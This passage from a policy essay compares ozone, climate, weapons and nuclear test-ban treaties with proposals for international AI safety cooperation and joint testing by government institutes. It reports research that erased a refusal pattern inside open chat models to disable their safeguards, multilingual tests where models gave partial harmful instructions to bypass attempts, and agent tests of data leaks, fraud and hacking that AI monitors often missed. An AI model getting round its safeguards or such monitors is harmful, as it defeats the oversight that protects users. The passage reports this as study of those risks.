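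The panels gave the parties a shared basis for each decision. One panel assesses the atmosphere, while another advises on whether replacements work and what they cost. Scientists can also check countries' reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2025 the panels found that emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, were 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than could be explained by country reports and industry estimates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. This finding has not yet led to tougher rules. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. An AI treaty would have no equivalent of air samples that independent scientists can collect far from the source.

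### Trade limits and payments

A treaty that raised costs for its members could have moved CFC production to countries outside it. The 1987 text therefore required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, poorer members could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and richer members' exports to non-parties counted against their own limits. For example, if a richer member made 100 units and exported 20 to a non-party, its official consumption would be 100 instead of 80. A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans only by showing that it met the same limits.

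These rules became more powerful as membership grew, because a country outside the treaty had fewer places to buy and sell. They also strengthened the adjustment procedure, because a government that withdrew over a new limit would lose trade. The parties later used the same method to encourage countries to ratify amendments. In 1997 they banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not joined the Copenhagen Amendment.

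Poorer countries needed incentives to join as well as a threat, because most used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol let developing countries delay compliance by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, and in London the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for money and technology. Without them, rising consumption in Asia could have offset much of the reduction elsewhere.

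The fund is now short of money. In 2023 the parties gave it nearly $1 billion for three years, its largest budget ever. For 2027–2029, experts estimated it would need $1.2–1.7 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. They have not loosened the legal targets, but poorer countries will have less help meeting them.

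### Other explanations for the success

The ozone treaties had several advantages besides their design, and a single case is not enough to fully separate the effects of each. The timing of events and the differences between chemicals still give some idea of what each contributed.

Better science explains much of why the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened its terms in 1990, but they accepted the first cuts in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. British scientists had reported the hole in May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. They found it with measurements from their own research station, so the discovery did not result from the convention. The evidence that CFCs caused the hole became convincing within a year of the protocol's signing.

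**Substitutes.** Companies could replace CFCs in most uses by the mid-1990s, and it is hard to imagine governments agreeing to eliminate them otherwise. The London terms exempted essential uses of halons that had no adequate alternative, and aircraft still carry one halon to put out fires. But the prospect of regulation also helped produce the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had shelved its research on alternatives around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced.

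A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made production easier to count. DuPont alone made about a quarter. The large companies also expected to sell the replacements, so a phase-out threatened them less than it would have threatened companies with nothing else to sell. Frontier AI also has few developers, but a developer that holds back a model has no obvious substitute to sell.

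The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Estimates by its Environmental Protection Agency implied that the country would gain from further cuts even if it made them alone, mainly through fewer skin cancers. In the earlier model's terms, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had little or no temptation to cheat. This is probably the biggest difference from an AI race, in which each side fears losing its lead. It explains why the United States led in 1987, but not why countries that expected to lose from the cuts joined later.

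The treaty's design most clearly affected how quickly limits were tightened and which countries joined. When new evidence and substitutes made governments willing to go further, they could set binding limits within months, and the trade rules and the fund brought in countries that might have stayed out. The design achieves much less when the parties disagree. In November 2026 they again failed to agree on measures against illegal trade or on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

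### The climate treaties

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change had the same two-stage form, which the Council of Europe later used for AI. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets that required industrialized countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It took more than seven years to enter into force, and the United States never ratified it.

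One reason was that Kyoto set no targets for poorer countries, whereas Montreal had let them delay their cuts until a set date. Months before the Kyoto deal, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that bound only the richer countries. Kyoto also had no trade limits to make staying out costly.

Its procedure for change was also much slower. New targets required an amendment, which three-quarters of the parties had to ratify. In 2012 governments agreed on a second round of cuts for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment did not enter into force until December 31, 2020, the last day of that period.

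Governments changed approach with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each country writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Almost every country joined, including China, India and the United States, though the United States has since left twice. This fits Gilligan's point that an agreement can have many members without limiting them all to what the least willing will accept. But each country decides how much to promise and faces no penalty for missing its target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% above their 1990 level. Projections of future warming have fallen since 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper.

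Better procedures alone would not have made climate change as easy to address as ozone loss. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, the alternatives were expensive in the 1990s, and the cost of cutting emissions fell on many industries at once.

HFCs allow a partial comparison of the ozone and climate regimes, because both have covered them. Kyoto limited HFC emissions as part of a basket of greenhouse gases. Even so, HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, when governments brought HFCs under the ozone treaty and limited their production and consumption directly. The Ozone Secretariat argues that this approach suited HFCs better than the climate regime's control of emissions, because substitutes already existed for many uses. Almost the same governments belong to both regimes, so membership cannot explain the better result. The HFC case favors setting strict terms for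 a part of a problem that has few producers and workable substitutes.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also sets specific limits in separate protocols. Governments adopted three protocols with the convention and have added two since, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The laser ban shows that a strong rule can still pass, but few armed forces had much to lose by giving up those weapons.

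Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are a harder case because leading military powers are developing them. Members agreed in 2013 to begin discussing them. In October 2026, the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. That month, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

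The convention's 128 parties met in November but could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The parties did agree to start developing rules.

After 13 years, the parties have moved from discussing the subject to drafting something. Over a similar period, the ozone negotiators went from opening talks in 1981 to banning new halon production in richer countries from 1994. The weapons talks have no voting rule to overcome a holdout, no trade penalty for countries that stay out and no fund to compensate those that give something up. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a software change could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous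 one. Above all, a state that accepted limits would fear losing an advantage to a rival that did not.

Governments blocked by the consensus rule have sometimes negotiated treaties outside the convention. One group, frustrated with weak limits on landmines, agreed on a complete ban in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are much stricter than anything the consensus talks had produced. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia announced that they would leave the landmine ban.

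## The partial nuclear test ban: a first step that stalled

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments said in the preamble that they wanted to end all nuclear tests, including underground ones, and would keep negotiating until they did. More than sixty years later, no treaty banning all underground tests is in force.

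### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

The push for a ban came largely from public fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. By 1958 the three nuclear powers were negotiating a ban on all tests, and they stopped testing for almost three years while they talked.

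They disagreed mainly over verification. An open-air test releases debris that other countries can collect once it drifts across their borders, but an underground test has to be detected mainly from the shaking it causes. In 1958, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. But instruments could not always distinguish a small test from a small earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

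The two sides spent years bargaining over the number of inspections, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The United States first asked for about 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, then none, then two or three. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six.

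Even if the two sides had split that small difference, they would still have had to agree on how an inspection would work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted to keep testing in every environment. Their opposition could have defeated a full ban in the Senate, where treaties need a two-thirds majority. The American case for inspections also rested partly on Air Force analysts' large overestimate of the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that the mistake went uncorrected for years.

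On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, because it would avoid the problem of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Negotiators finished the text that month. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support by agreeing to conditions that included a vigorous program of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

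The treaty therefore covered the tests that each side could detect without entering the other's territory. AI training runs are easier to hide than nuclear tests, so an AI agreement limited in the same way might leave out much of the danger.

### What the treaty changed

The table uses yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which run to September 1996. The above-ground figures for 1945–1963 include a few underwater tests.

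| Countries | Above ground, 1945–1963 | Underground, 1945–1963 | Above ground, 1964–1996 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France, China, India | 4 | 5 | 69 | 178 |

The three original parties stopped all above-ground testing. France and China refused to join, but France moved its tests underground after 1974 and China after 1980. This was a large gain for public health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

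The treaty did not slow weapons development. The three parties averaged 31 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. Most nuclear tests were used to develop weapons or study their effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. In the decades after the treaty, engineers used underground tests to develop warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

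### Better detection, but no full ban

Soviet negotiators withdrew Khrushchev's offer of inspections after the treaty was signed. Meanwhile, American detection instruments improved. In July 1965, officials at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, according to the agency's internal history (1968). Three was the most Khrushchev had offered, so the two sides could have settled if the number of inspections had been the only obstacle.

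The agency also suggested a practical way to strengthen the modest treaty in stages, by extending the ban to any underground test large enough to identify from a distance and lowering the limit as detection improved. The Joint Chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could still cheat, and that the United States needed larger tests to develop anti-missile warheads and missiles with several warheads. By 1966 they were arguing that a full ban would harm national security.

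The two superpowers did not agree on an underground limit until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped tests at 150 kilotons from March 1976. This limit was ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb and left weapons designers free to do most of what they wanted. As Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business*, the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal called the treaty a "disgraceful conspiracy". A companion treaty in 1976 covered explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation. This treaty was more useful as a first step because the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle and both sides had to work out procedures for them.

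President Jimmy Carter reopened talks on a full ban in 1977. The Soviet Union moved toward the American position on verification and offered to suspend civilian explosions. But the American weapons laboratories insisted they needed tests to make sure existing warheads still worked, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep small tests. Carter reduced his proposal to a five-year ban, then a three-year one. The talks ended after he lost the 1980 election.

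In the late 1980s, American and Soviet scientists placed instruments near each other's test sites and showed that they could detect even a muffled one-kiloton explosion. This weakened the objection that countries could cheat on a ban, but opponents who wanted new weapons still had reasons to refuse one, and they began to rely more on the need to check old warheads.

### The 1991 conference

Countries without nuclear weapons tried to turn the partial ban into a full one through its amendment rule. Any party could propose a change, and one-third of the parties could force the three original signatories, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, to call a conference. An amendment then needed the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three original signatories, so each of the three had a veto.

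In August 1988, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed extending the ban to underground tests. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, had persuaded them to act and spent the next months gathering support for a conference. In January 1991, 100 of the treaty's 117 parties met in New York, according to the UN Secretariat's *1995 Review and Extension Conference* (1995).

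Most of them favored the amendment. The Soviet Union also supported a full ban by then, but the United States and Britain made clear they would block one. They and some other governments argued that a simple amendment could not deal properly with verification, although the proposal included a separate protocol on the subject.

Supporters were certain to lose a vote on the amendment, so they asked the conference to let its president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, continue consultations and reconvene the parties at an appropriate time. The motion passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. The United States and Britain voted against it but could not veto a procedural motion. An amendment needed 59 votes, so the same 74 countries could have passed one if no party had held a veto.

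The veto settled the outcome in 1991, but the two governments behind it still wanted to test, so a simple majority rule might not have stopped American tests. Any party could leave on three months' notice, and the treaty had no trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty to make leaving expensive.

The parties never adopted the amendment. At an informal meeting in August 1993, they welcomed a decision by the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to begin work on a separate treaty. Johnson argues that the possibility of reconvening the amendment conference had helped keep pressure on the nuclear powers.

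### The comprehensive ban and its 44 vetoes

Governments had also begun to stop testing voluntarily. The Soviet Union announced a pause in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. That autumn, the US Congress attached a nine-month pause to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected to the pause but signed the bill, which included money for several states that mattered in the coming election. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the pause.

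Countries negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. India blocked the consensus needed to adopt it there, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on September 10, 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections.

The partial ban had needed only three ratifications and took effect about two months after its signing. To take effect, the comprehensive ban needs ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. The rule was meant to ensure that the ban bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programs but had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In practice, it lets any of the 44 block the treaty from taking effect, even a country that never signs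 it.

In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty can't enter into force until all 44 of the countries it specifies have ratified, and it still lacks ratifications from nine of them: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

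The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. In a mostly party-line vote of 48 to 51, the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

Even so, most nuclear powers have stopped testing. The Soviet Union conducted its last acknowledged test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. India and Pakistan last tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested since, most recently in 2017. The monitoring network already works. In 2006, when it was only 60% complete, 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test.

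This restraint depends on voluntary pauses and has become less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. President Donald Trump also accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which they deny. If the comprehensive test ban treaty were in force, other countries could request an inspection.

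### Did the partial ban use up the pressure for a full one?

Johnson thinks the partial ban made disarmament harder. Campaigners had favored a full ban but focused on the health effects of fallout. She argues that once tests moved underground, much of the pressure to end them disappeared. Around 1990, polls found that most British people did not know underground tests were still going on.

Governments also tried to keep the remaining tests out of public view. In December 1970, an underground explosion in Nevada sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, and some particles reached Canada. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how the American and Soviet governments tacitly agreed not to publicize each other's radioactive leaks, partly to avoid criticism of testing in general.

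When people learned of a leak, the pressure could return quickly. After two Soviet tests released radioactive material in February 1989, the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on television to call for protests, and tens of thousands of people joined. Many observers credit the movement with forcing the Soviet government to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. Similarly, after Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its open-air tests, France moved them underground and continued testing for two more decades. An AI agreement that stopped only the failures people can see could likewise weaken support for limits on more dangerous work inside companies.

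Interest may also have faded after 1963 because relations between the superpowers improved and American peace activists turned to the Vietnam War. In the early 1980s, huge anti-nuclear movements arose in Europe and the United States, but they focused mainly on new missiles. Johnson was also closely involved in the dispute, as coordinator of Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992. The partial ban probably removed some of the pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

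Defenders of the treaty argue that nothing better was available. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history calls a full ban "impossible" in 1963. Officials have an obvious reason to describe their own failure that way, but the negotiating record largely supports them. Khrushchev was backing away from inspections, and the Joint Chiefs supported even the partial ban only on the condition that testing continued. If 15 of the 80 senators who approved the partial ban had opposed a full one, the Senate would have rejected it. Holding out for a full ban would probably have meant more fallout, with no assurance of a better treaty later.

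Defenders also credit the partial ban with making later arms control possible. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) says it helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The evidence for this is weaker. Johnson attributes that treaty mainly to the superpowers' shared interest, which grew after the Cuban missile crisis, in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The direct link is that the preamble to the 1968 treaty repeats the partial ban's promise to seek an end to all tests.

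That promise became more useful in the 1990s because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years. The nuclear powers wanted its members to extend it in 1995, so countries without nuclear weapons could demand progress on a test ban in return. The partial ban had no such deadline. Its parties had promised to keep negotiating, but they lost nothing under the treaty if the talks failed. An expiry date might have given critics of testing more leverage, but it would also have risked letting the ban lapse and open-air tests resume.

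## Joint AI safety research between governments and between rivals

The test-ban talks of 1958 began with scientists from both sides working together on how to detect a nuclear explosion. Many proposals for AI would begin the same way, with governments doing joint safety research before they try to agree on limits.

Sharing safety knowledge can benefit the country that gives it away. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations in the early 1960s. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI accidents can also cross borders. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and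 colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety standards.

Joint research doesn't require any company to delay a model, so governments can agree to it while they keep competing. It can also give them shared ways of testing models, which a later agreement would need. For example, a ban on releasing models that can carry out major cyberattacks would be hard to apply if each government tested for that ability differently.

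### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build stronger AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful. Tests of dangerous abilities can have a similar effect, because testers try to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include that instruction in their products.

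Other projects could reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a power grid, researchers might need to know the grid's weak points, which no government wants to show a rival.

Bucknall and colleagues looked for kinds of research that avoid these problems. They asked whether working with a rival on a subject could:

- advance the most capable AI in the world
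- help the rival catch up
- expose other sensitive information
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They applied these criteria to four areas. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including shared definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are methods for testing what models can do.

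| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

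Protocols seemed safest because the parties mostly write down what they already know. Verification also seemed fairly safe because it can be limited to confirming a specific claim. For example, checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than identifying all the data the developer used. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory, similarly limits observers to certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

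Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train harmful systems. A rival can learn from evaluations how to get more out of its own models, and tests for biological or cyber weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and the risks vary within each area. Software for running tests, for instance, is much less sensitive than a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. The paper also leaves out the benefits of each kind of cooperation, so a low rating doesn't mean a project is worth doing. Two governments could safely agree on a vague list of best practices and gain almost nothing.

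### Measuring computing power and looking inside models

Suppose the United States and China jointly developed a device that measures how much computing power a data center uses, so that each could check whether the other was keeping to a limit on training runs. Neither side would learn from the measurements how to build a better model. Designing the device could be more sensitive if it required detailed knowledge of advanced chips, though researchers have proposed versions that work independently of the chip. One country might also hide a flaw in the device and use it to report false numbers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

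If the device worked, it would make cheating easier to catch, which could make a larger agreement possible. Joint development might matter because a government is unlikely to trust a meter that its rival built alone.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is harder to judge. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate it, but their criteria suggest it is riskier than measuring computing power, because understanding a model can help engineers improve it. In 2022, a Stanford-led team developed a new model architecture using a test based on earlier interpretability research into how models continue repeated patterns.

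Safety research can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models that anyone could download, and traced their refusals of harmful requests to a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers erased that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing. Their result could help a developer design stronger protections or a rival disable existing ones.

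How much a joint project would reveal depends on which model it studies. Researchers already publish a lot of interpretability work, so two governments could study a freely downloadable model together at little extra risk. Studying a company's unreleased model would expose much more. An agreement on interpretability would therefore need to specify which models researchers could examine and who could see the results.

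### What scientists from rival countries agreed on

American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017, American researchers in the field had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most American papers had no foreign co-author.

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify research priorities. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as scientists from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Contributors spoke for themselves and did not commit their employers to anything.

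A committee of eight scientists had prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and from existing research agendas. Participants commented on it in writing and in person, and the organizers revised it over several rounds to reflect points of broad agreement. Song and colleagues grouped the resulting priorities into three areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring what harm a system could do, making those measurements repeatable, and letting outsiders test models without stealing them
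- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it to do so, and verifying the result
- **Control:** monitoring systems after release, intervening when something goes wrong, and helping society adapt

These areas cover most technical safety research, so they do little to help a government with a limited budget decide what to fund first. The document is more useful where it identifies information that competitors might want to share, such as the level of risk at which a developer should act, or a warning that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world. Song and colleagues caution that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

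The scientists met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, preparing society for AI failures and misuse, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also had a companion report on managing AI agents, which can act on their own. Contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and a research academy under China's industry ministry.

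The second meeting broadened the agenda but imposed no duties on anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe the text as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. More research would not create those incentives or hold developers accountable.

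### The network of government institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network to connect such institutes, TIME reported. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China had attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain but was not a founding member of the network, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

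Before the meeting, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, had urged the members to set objectives, deliverables and timelines. The members agreed to work on safety research, testing practices, common ways of interpreting results, and wider participation. They also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible. These agreements did not require any government to assess a particular model.

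Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency. Each funder announced its own contribution, and they did not pool the money. About a third was to come from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

In 2025 the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would use the network's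 discussions to advocate for US interests and rigorous measurement.

The network's new name reflects a narrower purpose. The network could still be just as useful, since a later agreement would depend on good measurements. But its members have concentrated on how to test a model and have not agreed on what should happen if the model fails.

### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They gave the model school math problems and a reading test that included unanswerable questions, to see whether it would make up answers. Both sets of questions were already too easy to distinguish the best models, but the institutes mainly wanted to see whether they would get the same results as each other. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation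 Models* reports what they found:

| Institute | Math score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |

The institutes compared their code for the math test and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers in different ways. Removing these differences brought the scores close together. The reading scores differed because the American team had deliberately given the model more detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions.

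Such differences would cause serious trouble in a binding agreement. If a treaty restricted every model that scored above 80 on the reading test, the American institute would have found Llama over the limit, while the other two would have found it within the limit. The parties would need to agree on the testing method as well as the limit.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. This gave the network's members a good reason to cooperate, because few institutes have staff who can check answers in many languages.

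The second test, published in February 2025, examined whether safeguards hold up outside English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States did not take part.

The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments.

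The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user but still gave partial harmful instructions.

The results are only indicative. The institutes relied mostly on a single run per language and had few people to check the answers, and some prompts were literal translations that made little sense in the local culture. Vij and colleagues also didn't disclose which model received which scores, so the results put little public pressure on either developer.

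The members did not contribute on equal terms. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and led the analysis, while Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models or the measures and had no documented right to repeat the test. This is a weakness if joint research is meant to improve every party's ability to check compliance.

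The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The network published it alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Nine members took part, again without the United States. Kenya had a larger role, contributing new tasks and tools.

One part of the test, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to examine whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best results for a particular model and type of risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier test of conversations. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and tasks.

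The AI judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were more lenient than people. Governments that used them to monitor thousands of agents could miss many failures.

In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two freely downloadable models. They varied the instructions, the tools and the amount of text an agent could process. Raising that amount from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no additional successes. But the agents ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the test may have underestimated them. In a safety agreement, an underestimate like this could let a dangerous model pass.

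The members have since moved on to writing guidance, and completed their first best-practice document in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan further guidance on AI agents.

### No binding commitment so far

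The network's technical work has become more ambitious, moving from school math to agents that can attempt cyberattacks, but its members' obligations have not grown in the same way. Its guidance is voluntary, and no member has to test a model, share the results or act on them.

Some institutes would struggle to carry out such a duty anyway. The British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models, so it relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, but Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that one of the most important choices ahead is what happens when its researchers discover a serious risk.

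China still does not belong to the network, though Chinese scientists contribute to the Singapore Consensus. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a separate dialogue between the Chinese and US governments. Security concerns alone do not explain China's absence from the first two joint tests. The tests used models that anyone could download and mostly public test questions, so China could have taken part without learning many secrets.

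Neither the network nor the Singapore Consensus has produced a binding commitment. Europe has binding AI rules, but they came before the network first met. The European Union's AI law took effect in August 2024, and the Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature that September. The two years since the network first met are a short time for diplomacy, and binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. But that convention had a procedure for adding protocols, while the network has no treaty to which its members could add new duties.

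Joint research has helped put binding terms into effect when scientists used it to answer a question that was delaying a particular agreement. In the 1980s, the US Senate had not approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, partly because of doubts about measuring the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on stricter verification terms in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The AI network's tests have not been tied to a rule in this way.

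There is little evidence that joint research has taken the place of binding international limits on frontier models. Governments were not close to agreeing on such limits in 2024, and the Council of Europe's treaty contains none. Joint research could still become a substitute if governments respond to each new incident by commissioning another study, especially when developers already have the means to prevent such incidents. The French institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. Governments could apply this advice to their next joint test by agreeing beforehand that a developer whose model fails must fix the problem before releasing the model.

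## The US-China channel for AI incidents

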